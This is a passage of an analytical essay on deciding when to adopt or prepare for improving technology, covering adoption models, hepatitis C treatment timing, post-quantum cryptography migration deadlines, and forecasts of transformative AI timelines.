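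Mollick suggests that people planning a project do the wait calculation by estimating how long the project will take, how much AI will improve in that time, and whether the improvement would save more time than they would spend waiting for it. But he also gives several reasons to be wary of this calculation. The two serious ones are that progress might stop and that people who wait don't learn. He says he could never have got an AI to help him build a game if he hadn't spent years building games himself.

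Putting numbers into the formula suggests that even very fast progress would justify waiting less often than his examples imply. If AI halved the time a project takes every year, the threshold, 1/g, would be about 17 months, so a one-year project should start immediately. If it halved the time every six months, the threshold would still be almost nine months. Only the part of the work that AI speeds up counts towards the threshold. If a two-year study needs a year of interviews, which people have to do at their own pace, and a year of analysis, better AI could shorten only the analysis.

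For a project like this, the order of the work matters more than the starting date. If AI halves the analysis time every year, a researcher who could do the two parts in either order should do the interviews first. The analysis would then take 6 months instead of 12, and the whole study would take 18 months instead of 24, with no delay in starting.

The case for waiting also assumes that starting now commits you to today's technology, which isn't true of most AI work. A reader commented under Mollick's essay that a starship's crew can't adopt engines developed after they leave, whereas a team can switch to a new model in the middle of a project and keep its data, its tests and its understanding of the problem. The reader advised being ready to adopt progress when it arrives. This seems right for most projects, except those whose only purpose is to get around a weakness of the current model.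 Mollick reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, apparently told entrepreneurs not to build around GPT-4's limitations because GPT-5 would fix most of them. Altman was selling the next model, so his listeners had reason to discount the forecast, but the reasoning is sound, because a workaround is no longer useful once a new model removes the weakness.

Mollick's own case doesn't fit the formula well. The formula describes a task that gradually becomes faster, but he was describing a task that computers couldn't do and then suddenly could. A model in which a single better version arrives on an unknown date fits his case better.

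### A better version with an uncertain date

Economists usually study this as a decision about a purchase. A machine costs 100 and yields 10 a year forever. A better version will also cost 100 but yield 16 a year. It arrives at a constant hazard rate of h per year. The discount rate is 5%, so the old machine's income is worth 200 today and the new one's will be worth 320 on the day it arrives.

A buyer who ignores the option to wait will pay 100 for an investment worth 200. Smith and Ulu (2012), in *Technology Adoption with Uncertain Future Costs and Quality*, call this the simple net present value model. They compare it with a model in which the buyer can wait but buy only once, and another in which the buyer can wait and buy more than once.

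If the buyer can buy only once, taking the old machine means missing the extra 6 a year that the new one would have brought, a loss worth 120 when it arrives. Waiting has a cost too. Each year without a machine loses 10 of income but saves 5 of interest on the unspent 100, so the net cost is 5 a year. Waiting is better if the yearly chance of avoiding the loss is worth more than that:

120 × h > 5

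The buyer should turn down an investment worth twice its price if the better technology has more than about a 4.2% chance of arriving in any given year, which puts its expected arrival less than 24 years away.

A buyer who can buy again loses less by buying the old machine. When the new version arrives, the buyer can pay another 100 for an improvement worth 120, so having bought early costs only that second payment. Waiting is then better if 100 × h > 5, meaning the expected arrival is less than 20 years away.

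The option to upgrade makes little difference in this example because the upgrade costs almost as much as it is worth. With a trade-in that cuts the price of upgrading to 50, the buyer should wait only if they expect the new version within 10 years. If upgrading is free, the buyer should never wait. Manufacturers of heavy machinery rarely offer free upgrades, but software subscriptions often include them, which is another reason people who use AI tools seldom gain by waiting.

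These thresholds would be lower if the date were known. The buyer should then wait only if the new version was less than about 16 years away, or 14 with the option to buy again. An uncertain date favours waiting because the new version might come early, which is valuable, as in the lotteries over dates. So a buyer who expects the new version in 18 years on average should wait if the hazard is constant, but would wrongly buy the old one if they treated that average as a known date.

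The published models allow for many improvements of uncertain size. Balcer and Lippman (1984), in *Technological expectations and adoption of improved technology*, found that a firm should buy when the gap between the best technology available and the one it owns exceeds a threshold. They also claimed that faster progress raises the threshold. Kornish (1999), in *On optimal replacement thresholds with technological expectations*, found an error in their proof of this claim, so it needs more support than they gave it.

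Farzin, Huisman and Kort (1998), in *Optimal Timing of Technology Adoption*, found that a firm should adopt more slowly than the simple calculation implies if it can't reverse its choice and knows neither when the next improvement will come nor how large it will be. They also concluded that if the firm can switch several times, the simple calculation is correct for every switch except the last, which would make waiting much less important for anyone who can upgrade. But Ulrich Doraszelski later showed that the waiting threshold is higher than the simple calculation implies even when a firm can switch a limited number of times, according to Hoppe's (2002) survey, *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*. The machine example is consistent with Doraszelski's result. The buyer can buy twice, and the first purchase is worthwhile by the simple calculation, but waiting is still better if the new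 version is expected within 20 years.

Smith and Ulu prove that the option to buy again favours buying sooner as long as quality never falls. Under that condition, if a buyer limited to one purchase should buy now, so should a buyer who can purchase repeatedly. They also show that the condition is necessary, using an example in which the buyer has three periods left and owns a machine of quality 1. A machine of quality 2.8 costs 3 now, one of quality 2 will be free in the next period, and one of quality 3 will be free in the last. A buyer limited to one purchase should buy the first machine, but one who can choose repeatedly should wait, take the free machine of quality 2, and replace it a period later.

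Higher quality today can be a reason to delay buying. In another of their examples, a machine's price stays at 9.5 while its quality climbs towards 10 over eight periods. If quality starts at 6, the buyer should buy immediately and replace the machine in the fourth period. If it starts at 6.5, the buyer should wait one period, buy once and keep the machine, because too little improvement remains to justify a second purchase.

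Firms do seem to take expected improvements into account. Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, found empirical evidence that they influence buyers. Hoppe describes the basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking developed in 1949. The first major US producer adopted it in 1964, and by 1968 it accounted for only 12.2% of the country's steel capacity. Doraszelski argues that firms may have been waiting for the technology to mature. But slow adoption alone is weak evidence for that, because a firm might also be waiting to find out whether the existing version works, or for a competitor to try it first.

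Competition can also favor acting early. Hoppe notes that if the first firm to adopt a technology takes business from the rest, firms may adopt early to get ahead of one another. In a follow-up paper, Kennedy (2013) argues that his voyagers are in a similar race, since only the first to arrive can be sure of a return on their investment.

### When the chance of arrival changes

If the hazard is constant, a buyer who is right to wait today will be right to keep waiting until the new version arrives. If the hazard is falling, the buyer should wait at first and give up once it drops below the threshold. If it is rising, the reason to wait gets stronger each year, so a buyer who was right to start waiting should not give up before the new version arrives.

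Falling hazards are common because years without a breakthrough are evidence that it is hard. Suppose the buyer who can buy again, and who should wait only while the hazard is above 5%, starts out thinking the true hazard is equally likely to be 20% or 2%. The average is 11%, so the buyer waits. After eight or nine years without the new version, the average has fallen below 5%, and the buyer should buy the old machine, even though it is no better or cheaper than before. Balcer and Lippman found this effect in their model, where an old technology that wasn't worth buying may become worth buying as time passes without an advance.

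*Optimal technology adoption when the arrival rate of new technologies changes* (2015) studies an arrival rate that jumps up or down if no new technology has arrived within a certain period. For a given average time between arrivals, more variation in that time can make firms invest sooner if the rate is going to rise, and later if it is going to fall. The paper also finds that firms invest sooner when they are less sure when the rate will change, contrary to the standard result that uncertainty encourages waiting.

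### Hepatitis C, 2011 to 2014

Patients with hepatitis C, a virus that slowly scars the liver, had to decide whether to start treatment or wait. Until 2011 the standard treatment was up to 48 weeks of interferon injections with the drug ribavirin. It often caused flu-like illness, anaemia and depression, and it cured only 40–50% of patients with genotype 1, the most common type of the virus in the United States. Many doctors and patients put off treatment, a practice doctors called "warehousing", because they knew better drugs were in trials.

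The better drugs came in stages:

| US approval | Treatment | Cure rate in trials, previously untreated genotype 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2011 | Interferon and ribavirin | 40–50% |
| May 2011 | The same with telaprevir or boceprevir | about 65–75% |
| December 2013 | Sofosbuvir with interferon and ribavirin, for 12 weeks | about 90% |
| October 2014 | Sofosbuvir with ledipasvir in one daily pill, without interferon | about 94–99% |

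The 2011 drugs raised the cure rate but added side effects, and patients still had to take interferon. By then, trials of treatments without interferon were going well, so many patients had good reason to wait again.

Whether a hepatitis C patient should wait usually depended on how much scarring they had, which doctors grade from F0 (none) to F4 (cirrhosis). Patients at F0 to F2 could generally wait under observation, while those at F3 or F4 had a much stronger reason to start with the drugs available, because the disease progresses gradually through the stages. If a patient has roughly a 10% chance of moving up a stage each year, the chance of reaching cirrhosis within three years is 27% from F3, about 3% from F2, and 0.1% from F1. Waiting from 2011 to 2014 raised a patient's chance of a cure by around 25 percentage points and let them avoid interferon altogether.

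The rule was hardest on patients with cirrhosis. They had the most to lose by waiting, but interferon was less likely to cure them and more likely to harm them. It was usually too dangerous for those whose livers were already failing.

Trying interferon first didn't usually rule out a later cure, since the newer drugs cured most people for whom interferon hadn't worked. But interferon made patients ill for up to a year, so those with little liver scarring had little reason to start early instead of waiting.

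How much harm waiting did is uncertain. No large trial assigned patients either to start interferon or to wait several years for its successors, so estimates rest on how the disease progresses without treatment. Those estimates suggest that waiting did little harm to most patients with mild scarring. It probably did more harm to some, because the disease progresses much faster than average in some people and a biopsy samples so little of the liver that it can miss serious scarring. Patients who developed cirrhosis while waiting could still be cured of the virus in 2014, but their risk of liver cancer would remain raised.

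Some patients also had to keep waiting after the drug arrived. Sofosbuvir was priced at $84,000 for a 12-week course in the United States, and many insurers and state health programmes at first paid for it only at F3 or F4. This excluded people with mild disease, who had been the best candidates for waiting.

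## How early must preparation start when the date is unknown?

A patient can start taking a better drug soon after it arrives, but a defence against a threatening breakthrough has to be ready beforehand, and preparing it may take years. A clear example is a quantum computer large enough to break the encryption that protects most internet traffic. No such machine is publicly known to exist, and experts' estimates of when one will be built differ by decades. Organisations still have to decide when to start replacing their encryption.

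### Recording now and reading later

Two computers that have had no earlier contact can agree on a secret key over a public line, then use it to encrypt what they send. They have mostly done this with RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography. Both methods rely on mathematical problems that would take an ordinary computer far too long to solve, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could solve these problems quickly.

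An eavesdropper who can't read an encrypted conversation can still record it, including the opening messages in which the two computers agreed on their key. Once a large enough quantum computer exists, the eavesdropper can work out the key from those messages and decrypt the rest. Security engineers call this "harvest now, decrypt later". Adopting better encryption protects only new messages, because the eavesdropper already has the old ones.

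The summary of the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) notes that attackers already have the technology to copy and archive encrypted traffic. IBM, which sells help with replacing encryption, says they are already doing so. That is plausible, but copying leaves little trace, so outsiders can't tell how much anyone has stored. The US executive order of June 2026, which Embedded Computing Design reprints in *President Trump Announces Executive Order 14412* (2026), mentions only a risk that adversaries are collecting data to decrypt later.

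The same mathematics protects digital signatures, which show that a software update or a message comes from its supposed sender. The EFF, a digital rights group, warns that someone with a powerful enough quantum computer could impersonate others and insert malware into the core of a computer system. Nobody can forge signatures this way until such a computer exists, so Google's *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* describes the threat to encryption as relevant today and the threat to signatures as a future one.

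The defence is *post-quantum cryptography*, which runs on ordinary computers, and no known quantum method can break it. NIST, the US standards body, published its first standards for it in August 2024. Migration, which means replacing the old methods throughout an organisation, is slow because they are built into so many products, devices and contracts.

### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, who co-founded a quantum security company, reduced the problem to three lengths of time:

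- X is how long the data has to stay secret.
- Y is how long migration takes.
- Z is how long it will be until the machine exists.

The data is safe only if

X + Y ≤ Z

Y is a lead time, familiar from any project with a deadline. The less familiar term is X, the number of years the information must stay secret. In *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, Mosca (2015) argued that systems meant to keep secrets for a long time have to migrate sooner than others. Under the inequality, each additional year of secrecy means migrating one year earlier.

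Suppose a hospital group's records must stay secret for 10 years, migrating to new encryption will take 5 years, and a machine that can break the old encryption will arrive in 9. If the group starts now, it will still be sending some records under the old encryption in year 5, and those must stay secret until year 15. An attacker who stored them could read them from year 9. The secrecy period and the migration time add up to 15 years, which is 6 years longer than the time until the machine arrives, so the group should have started six years ago and finished last year.

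Migration still reduces exposure even if it starts late. Records sent more than a year ago will no longer need protection when the machine arrives, so the exposed records are those sent from a year ago until migration finishes in year 5, or six years' worth. If the group could migrate in three years instead of five, it would expose four years' worth. If it didn't migrate before the machine arrived, it would expose ten.

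The inequality also assumes that no data is protected until the whole migration is finished, but most organisations can choose what to move first. In this example, any data that needs at most four years of secrecy is safe even if it moves last, since 4 + 5 = 9. The group can therefore reduce the damage by starting with the records that must stay secret longest, even if the migration takes just as long.

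For signatures, X is usually zero, so the same group would have four years to spare. The exception is equipment that can only recognise the old signatures and can't be updated. If such a device will stay in service for fifteen years, those fifteen years take the place of X.

People also disagree about Y. In a 2023 survey that IBM cites, most business leaders expected the transition to take more than a decade. If Y were 10 years rather than 5, the hospital group would be 11 years late.

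### The best date when Z is uncertain

The inequality needs one number for Z, but a forecaster can offer only an arrival distribution, F(t). Leave stored data aside for a moment, and let

- c be the cost of being ready one year earlier, including money spent sooner, slower systems and staff taken off other work;
- d be the cost of each year in which the machine exists and the organisation isn't ready.

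If the organisation plans to be ready in year s, it can consider postponing by a year. That saves c for certain. It costs d only if the machine already exists, which has probability F(s). Postponing is therefore worthwhile as long as d × F(s) is less than c, and the best readiness date is the one at which

F(s) = c/d

If an unprepared year costs ten times as much as a year of earlier readiness, the organisation should be ready by the 10% quantile date, when there is a 10% chance that the machine exists. The median date is the right target only if an unprepared year costs exactly twice as much as a year of earlier readiness. If the machine has a 10% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived, the 10% date is one year away and the median is almost seven years away.

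The later part of the distribution doesn't affect this choice. Two forecasters with medians of 15 and 50 years should recommend the same readiness date to this organisation if both give a 10% chance of arrival within five years. The chance that the machine ever comes matters only if it is below c/d. In that case F never reaches the required level, and the organisation does better to respond after the machine arrives than to prepare in advance.

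The rule assumes that harm builds up as long as the organisation is unprepared. A bank whose customers left for good on the first day would instead suffer a single loss, D. The bank should postpone only while D multiplied by the chance of arrival in the coming year is less than c. If D is 50 times c, it should be ready before the first year in which the chance of arrival exceeds 2%.

Stored data brings the date forward. A message sent in year s is exposed if the machine arrives at any time before the message stops being sensitive, in year s + X. Here d is the cost of an attacker reading a year's traffic while it is still sensitive, and the condition becomes

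F(s + X) = c/d

The best readiness date is therefore X years before the quantile date, and work has to start another Y years before that. If q is the number of years until the quantile date, work should start in q − X − Y years. This is Mosca's inequality with q in place of Z. If the hospital group's nine years were the 10% quantile and d were ten times c, it would be six years late, as before. But if nine years were the median and the 10% quantile were four years away, it would be 11 years late. (This slightly exaggerates the urgency, because it counts a secret exposed a month before it expires as a full loss.)

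### What the expert survey implies

The best-known probability estimates for when this machine will arrive come from a survey that Mosca and Marco Piani have run for the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, since 2019. The survey defines the machine as a computer that can factor a 2048-bit number, the size RSA commonly uses, in under 24 hours. In the latest edition, the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, published in March 2026, 26 experts put the chance that it will exist within ten years at 28–49% on average, and within fifteen years at 51–70%.

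Each pair of numbers comes from one set of answers. Experts choose from seven ranges of probability, the widest running from 30% to 70%. Averaging the bottoms of the chosen ranges gives the lower number, and averaging the tops gives the higher one. The reports call these the "pessimistic" and "optimistic" readings. These labels are confusing because a late quantum computer is bad news for its builders but good news for security, as the cryptographer Bernstein (2025) remarks in *BSI study "The status of quantum computer development"*.

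A planner whose d is ten times c needs to know the date by which the chance of the breakthrough reaches 10%. The simplest way to get it from the ten-year figures is to assume a constant hazard. A 28% chance over ten years then means 3.2% a year, so the cumulative chance reaches 10% after 3.2 years. A 49% chance means 6.5% a year, which shortens the wait to 1.6 years. Counting from the start of 2026, the planner would have to be ready by early 2029 on the first figure, or by the middle of 2027 on the second.

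That is probably too early, because the experts don't think the hazard is constant. Their answers imply that it rises to between 7% and 10% a year in years 11 to 15. A rising hazard makes sense for a machine that engineers have to scale up. Google's Willow processor has 105 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and the attack needs at least thousands. The chance of success within the next year stays low until someone has built the intermediate machines.

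The previous edition, the Global Risk Institute's full *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*, shows the same pattern. In it, 18 of 32 experts gave the machine less than a 1% chance of arriving within five years. One called the odds "near-zero" within ten years and "exactly zero" within five. The experts' higher average was 34% for ten years and 14% for five. With a constant hazard, the ten-year figure would imply 19% for five years.

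A Weibull distribution with a smoothly rising hazard can fit both the ten-year and fifteen-year figures in the 2026 report. It puts the date by which the breakthrough has a 10% chance of having happened 2.7 to 5.5 years away, between late 2028 and mid-2031. The version of the curve that starts more steeply, when scaled to the 34% in the earlier edition, gives 14% for five years, matching the experts' estimate. The median falls between about 2036 and 2041. Someone who planned for the median when they should have planned for the 10% date would be seven to nine years late.

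The early part of the curve depends on very few people. Three of the 32 experts in the 2024 edition put the chance of arrival within five years at 50% or more, and they account for about half of the 14%. If those three had changed their minds, the 10% date would have been noticeably later, even though most of the profession's views had not changed.

Long-lived secrets are easier to plan for. If a message sent today has to stay secret for ten years, the relevant probability is F(10), which the experts estimated directly at 28–49%. Being ready now is therefore worthwhile if the loss from exposing a year's traffic would be more than about two to three and a half times the cost of being ready a year earlier. For signatures, where X is zero, planners need the part of the distribution on which the survey provides the least information.

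Ivezic (2026), in a commentary also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, doubts that the survey is still worth much. He notes that the panel has shrunk from 37 experts in 2023 to 26 and that none of them is based in China. He also argues that two or three people changing their answers could shift the results enough to make headlines. That argument is too strong for the latest change, in which the higher ten-year average rose from 34% to 49%. One expert moving up one range raises that average by at most 1.5 points, so the rise would take about ten such moves. But some of it may come from a change in who answered.

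His other objections are stronger. The survey's questions are about RSA, although many systems now use elliptic-curve cryptography, which a smaller quantum computer could break. Shaw, an analyst at the research firm GQI, calls the long-standing focus on RSA misguided for the same reason. The survey also closed before several important papers appeared in early 2026.

The public also might not hear about the first machine. Most of the 22 experts who commented on secret research thought it could shift the date by two years or more, according to Ivezic. Bernstein (2026) recalls that in 2023 he gave even odds of a secret machine by 2029 and of a public one by 2032. A defender needs to prepare for the earlier date, because an intelligence agency that could read everyone's messages would have good reason to keep that secret.

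### How the dates moved in 2026

Most of the news in 2026 was about how large a quantum computer must be to break current encryption. For several years the standard estimate for breaking RSA was 20 million qubits. In May 2025 the Google researcher Craig Gidney lowered it to under one million. According to ExecutiveBiz's *How to Prepare Your Organization for Q-Day* (2026), the start-up Iceberg Quantum estimated in February 2026 that about 100,000 qubits could break RSA within a week, and Google estimated in March that 500,000 could break the elliptic-curve keys behind Bitcoin within minutes.

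Also in March, researchers at the company Oratomic and at Caltech estimated the requirement at roughly 10,000 qubits for machines built from neutral atoms. This estimate deserves the least weight for now. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the web's infrastructure, says the researchers deliberately left out crucial details. Arqit, a security vendor, says Oratomic has raised $300 million based on its approach.

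These estimates describe machines that nobody has built, and the smaller ones would take longer. Iceberg Quantum's machine would need a week, so it wouldn't count as an arrival in the expert survey, which sets a limit of 24 hours. But that delay would matter little to an attacker trying to decrypt a diplomatic cable from 2026.

Still, better methods alone cut the estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA two-hundredfold in a few years. A forecaster who had watched only the number of qubits in laboratories would have missed this. Bernstein says he had already listed this narrow focus as a common mistake in his 2023 slides.

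Forecasts of the arrival date differ widely. Project Eleven (2026) has a baseline of 2033, with scenarios for 2030 and 2042. The head of IonQ expects the machine by the end of the current US administration, in January 2029. Project Eleven sells protection against quantum computers and IonQ sells quantum computers, so both gain when people expect an early arrival. An article that the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC republished calls arrival in the 2020s extremely unlikely.

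Governments and companies also set new migration deadlines in 2026, which people often mistake for forecasts. In March Google announced that it aims to finish its own migration by 2029. *Google Just Drew a Line in the Sand* (2026) contrasts this with NIST's plan to discourage the old methods from 2030 and disallow them from 2035. In June President Trump ordered US federal agencies to protect key agreement in their most important systems by the end of 2030 and signatures by the end of 2031, as Infosecurity Magazine reports in *Trump Issues Executive Order to Fast-Track Post-Quantum Migration*. Instructions issued two days later give the remaining systems until 2035, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Issues Marching Orders to Agencies for PQC Migration*. The instructions don't cover national security systems.

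Under the European Union's roadmap, member states are to begin in 2026 and critical infrastructure operators are to finish by the end of 2030, according to Ivezic. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, gives 2035 as the EU's date for encryption services more generally.

Cloudflare infers from Google's deadline and priorities that Google fears a quantum computer that can break current cryptography could arrive as soon as 2030. Google now puts signatures ahead of stored data, and signatures are in danger only once such a machine exists. Cloudflare may be right, but Google had already added post-quantum protection to its Chrome browser, so signatures may just be a larger share of the work that remains.

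The c/d rule shows how far a sensible deadline can be from the expected arrival. The table takes the rising-hazard curve from the expert survey and works backwards from three deadlines, treating each as a date for systems that hold no long-lived secrets:

| Deadline | Chance that the machine exists by then | Cost of an unprepared year at which this date is best |
|---|---|---|
| Google, end of 2029 | 6–17% | 6 to 18 times c |
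| US signatures, end of 2031 | 12–28% | 4 to 9 times c |
| Remaining US systems, end of 2035 | 28–49% | 2 to 4 times c |

Google could therefore be right to aim for 2029 even if it believes the machine will probably not arrive before 2036, as long as a year of being unprepared would hurt it many times more than a year of being ready early. That seems likely, because its signatures protect billions of phones and browsers. The survey predates the results of early 2026, so the true chances may be higher than those in the table. If they are, each deadline would be reasonable even if an unprepared year did less harm.

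The deadlines look much less cautious for stored data. A US agency that switches on the last permitted day, at the end of 2030, may have just sent messages that must stay secret for ten years, until the end of 2040. According to the survey, the machine has a 51–70% chance of existing by then. Agencies have instructions to move their most sensitive systems first, and they can finish early. But an agency with ten-year secrets that aims for 2030 accepts a more than even chance that the last of them will be exposed.

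IT Pro's *How seriously is your business taking the 'Q-Day' threat* (2026) cites a Bain & Company estimate that 90% of companies have no systems in place against quantum threats. It compares the situation to the millennium bug, on which the world spent about $300 billion. The EFF calls that analogy imperfect, and the most useful difference for planning is that programmers in the 1990s knew their deadline to the second.

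### The cost of starting too early

The running cost c, which has looked modest so far, can be much larger if the defence is immature. Utimaco's *What is the Mosca-theorem?* quotes Mosca's April 2015 estimate of a 1 in 7 chance that a quantum computer would break some important form of encryption by 2026 and a 1 in 2 chance by 2031. With d at ten times c, an organisation that trusted those odds should have aimed to be ready shortly before 2026. If its secrets had to stay safe for ten years, it should have switched almost at once. But the first standards were nine years away, so it would have had to choose among candidates that cryptographers were still testing.

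One of these candidates, SIKE, was a method of agreeing on keys. It was attractive because its keys were unusually small and the mathematical problem behind it had withstood attack for about a decade. In July 2022 NIST kept it as one of four candidates for further study. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack that recovered a SIKE key in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor. Earlier that year, another attack had broken Rainbow, a finalist among the signature schemes, in a weekend on a laptop.

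Adopting a weak defence early can expose stored data sooner than doing nothing. If someone had replaced elliptic-curve encryption with SIKE in 2020, a laptop could have decrypted their recorded messages in 2022, possibly decades before a quantum computer could have broken the original encryption.

When Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on real web connections in 2019, they always combined it with an elliptic-curve method instead of replacing that method. An attacker has to break both parts of such a *hybrid* to get the key. When SIKE failed, the connections were still as safe as they would have been without it, and the experiment had only used some extra computing and data. If SIKE had been sound, it would also have protected the messages against quantum computers. A hybrid therefore makes early preparation much less risky, though it can't prevent the ordinary programming errors that come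 with new software.

The case for moving early is weaker for signatures, since nobody can forge one with a machine that doesn't exist yet. The article republished by MEXC argues that engineers should weigh larger signatures, slower performance and immature code before rushing to switch, and that teams preoccupied with quantum computers may overlook bugs that attackers can exploit today. A common elliptic-curve signature takes 64 bytes, while a signature from the smallest version of ML-DSA, one of the new standards, takes 2,420.

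Higher costs delay the best date only modestly. If these problems doubled c, a planner who had been aiming to be ready by the 10% quantile date should aim for the 20% date instead. On the rising-hazard curve, that moves the target from 2.7–5.5 years away to 4.6–8.2 years away, a delay of two to three years. If migration takes five years or more, much of the work still has to begin now.

The usual way to reduce the risk of choosing badly is to make the choice easy to reverse. SiliconANGLE's *Google sets 2029 timeline for post-quantum cryptography migration* (2026) describes "crypto agility" as the ability to replace encryption methods quickly without disrupting services. According to Infosecurity Magazine, applications call a separate layer of software to encrypt data, rather than having a particular method written into them. That layer looks up which method the organisation currently uses.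 If the method fails, engineers change one policy instead of thousands of programs.

An organisation can put encryption in a separate layer so that the method is easy to replace, and it can start this work before it chooses a new method. Finding every place where it uses encryption and adding the layer may take years, but the work is useful whichever method turns out to be sound. If this agility cuts the time for a later switch from five years to one, the organisation can compare the candidate methods for four more years and still be ready by the same date.

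Agility protects signatures better than secrets. After the attack on SIKE, an agile organisation could have dropped it the next day and kept its new messages safe, but it could not have protected messages that someone had already recorded. Those need hybrid encryption from the start, because sending them can't be undone. Some signature checks, such as those fixed in a chip, are just as hard to change.

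The cost of preparing early also depends on when equipment is due for replacement. The US instructions tell agencies to build post-quantum requirements into their normal hardware replacement and software development, and to identify systems that can't support the new methods. An agency that buys a machine meant to last ten years in 2026, without checking that it supports the new methods, may have to replace it halfway through its life or keep using the old encryption until 2036.

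## When do forecasters expect transformative AI, and how firm are the dates?

AI forecasters' latest dates run from 2027 to 2098, partly because, unlike the experts in the quantum survey, they are not all answering the same question.

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean, roughly, AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers if it could have only one or the other. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

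On the forecasting website Metaculus, members of the public estimate when someone will build the first "general AI system". 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds Metaculus's definition too strict because it requires robotics, which remote jobs don't need, and too loose because it doesn't require the system to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas. Respondents also seem unusually interested in AI.

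The table adds Toby Ord's forecast in Forethought, the AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. That panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Median | 80% range, where given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, if nobody deliberately slows AI down | 2027 | – |
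| Daniel Kokotajlo, as Ord reports | 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 2027 to after 2050 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | – |
| Ord | 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 | 3 to 100 years away |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | Years to centuries (2022 and 2023 rounds) |
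| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | The same for every occupation | 2098 | – |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI | 2047, if before 2100 | – |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI | 2050, if before 2100 | – (middle 50%: 2039 to 2065) |

Some of these answers are already old. AI Impacts' respondents answered almost two years ago, and the Institute's panel answered before the report on Anthropic that led the AI Futures Project to move its dates earlier.

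People who run AI companies mostly give earlier dates than survey respondents do. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that AGI could arrive in 2028 or 2029, according to the Tom's Guide article *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In November, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, Inc. Russia reports. Both men work for a company that sells AI, and Hassabis has acknowledged using urgent language partly to get governments, economists and the public to take the technology more seriously.

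### What a single year leaves out

The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gives that only an 80% chance. The answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), about 20% by 2039 and about 60% by 2065. The implied chance doesn't reach 50% until about 2057.

These figures are approximate, because multiplying two medians doesn't always give the median of the individual products. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI arriving before 2100 at 80%, 50% and 100%. Assuming it does arrive before 2100, they put the chance of it arriving by 2050 at 20%, 50% and 90%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 16%, 25% and 90%, with a median of 25%.

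The Institute also asks about an unusually demanding event. Panellists forecast when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. To count, a system must be available to buy and must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

AI could change the world a great deal before it passes that test. On average, the same experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did. Their AGI answers imply only about 20% for 2039, though part of the gap may come from comparing an average with a median. 2050 is therefore probably later than this panel expects AI to become transformative.

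*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement among the experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Someone who knew which expert to trust would therefore still face a wide range in that expert's forecast.

One person's forecast can cover a wide range of dates. Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast, which has a median four years away, into US presidential terms. It gives a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% later still. Ord thinks most people who heard only "four years" would take it to mean three to five. By November, Kokotajlo and his co-authors had moved their forecast much earlier, to a 35–65% chance before 2028, but that still leaves at least a 35% chance that the AI will not have arrived by then.

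Their dates also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, a condition that headlines can easily omit. The AI Futures Project adopted this assumption for its forecasts in August. The November update calls for a pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary slowdown, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI support, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. If the companies slow down, transformative AI could arrive after 2027 without showing that the forecast was wrong.

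### The time-horizon trend

Much of the case for early dates rests on a measure called the *time horizon*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that take a person two hours, though it may need only minutes for each.

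Time horizons have grown exponentially, but estimates of the doubling time vary with the period and the forecaster. The last column shows how long the horizon would take to grow from a working week (40 hours) to a working year (2,000 hours), or 5.6 doublings.

| Estimate | Doubling time | From a week to a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original estimate, models since 2019 | 7 months | 40 months |
| Eli Lifland, April 2026 | 4.5 months | 25 months |
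| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | 4 months | 23 months |
| METR's November 2026 update, as the press reports it | 3.6 months | 20 months |
| METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 months |

Starting from November 2026, a one-year horizon would arrive in spring 2028 at the fastest of these rates and in early 2030 at the slowest. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. It argues that companies have been rapidly increasing the computing power they use for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and can't keep increasing it as fast once it makes up a large share of their spending.

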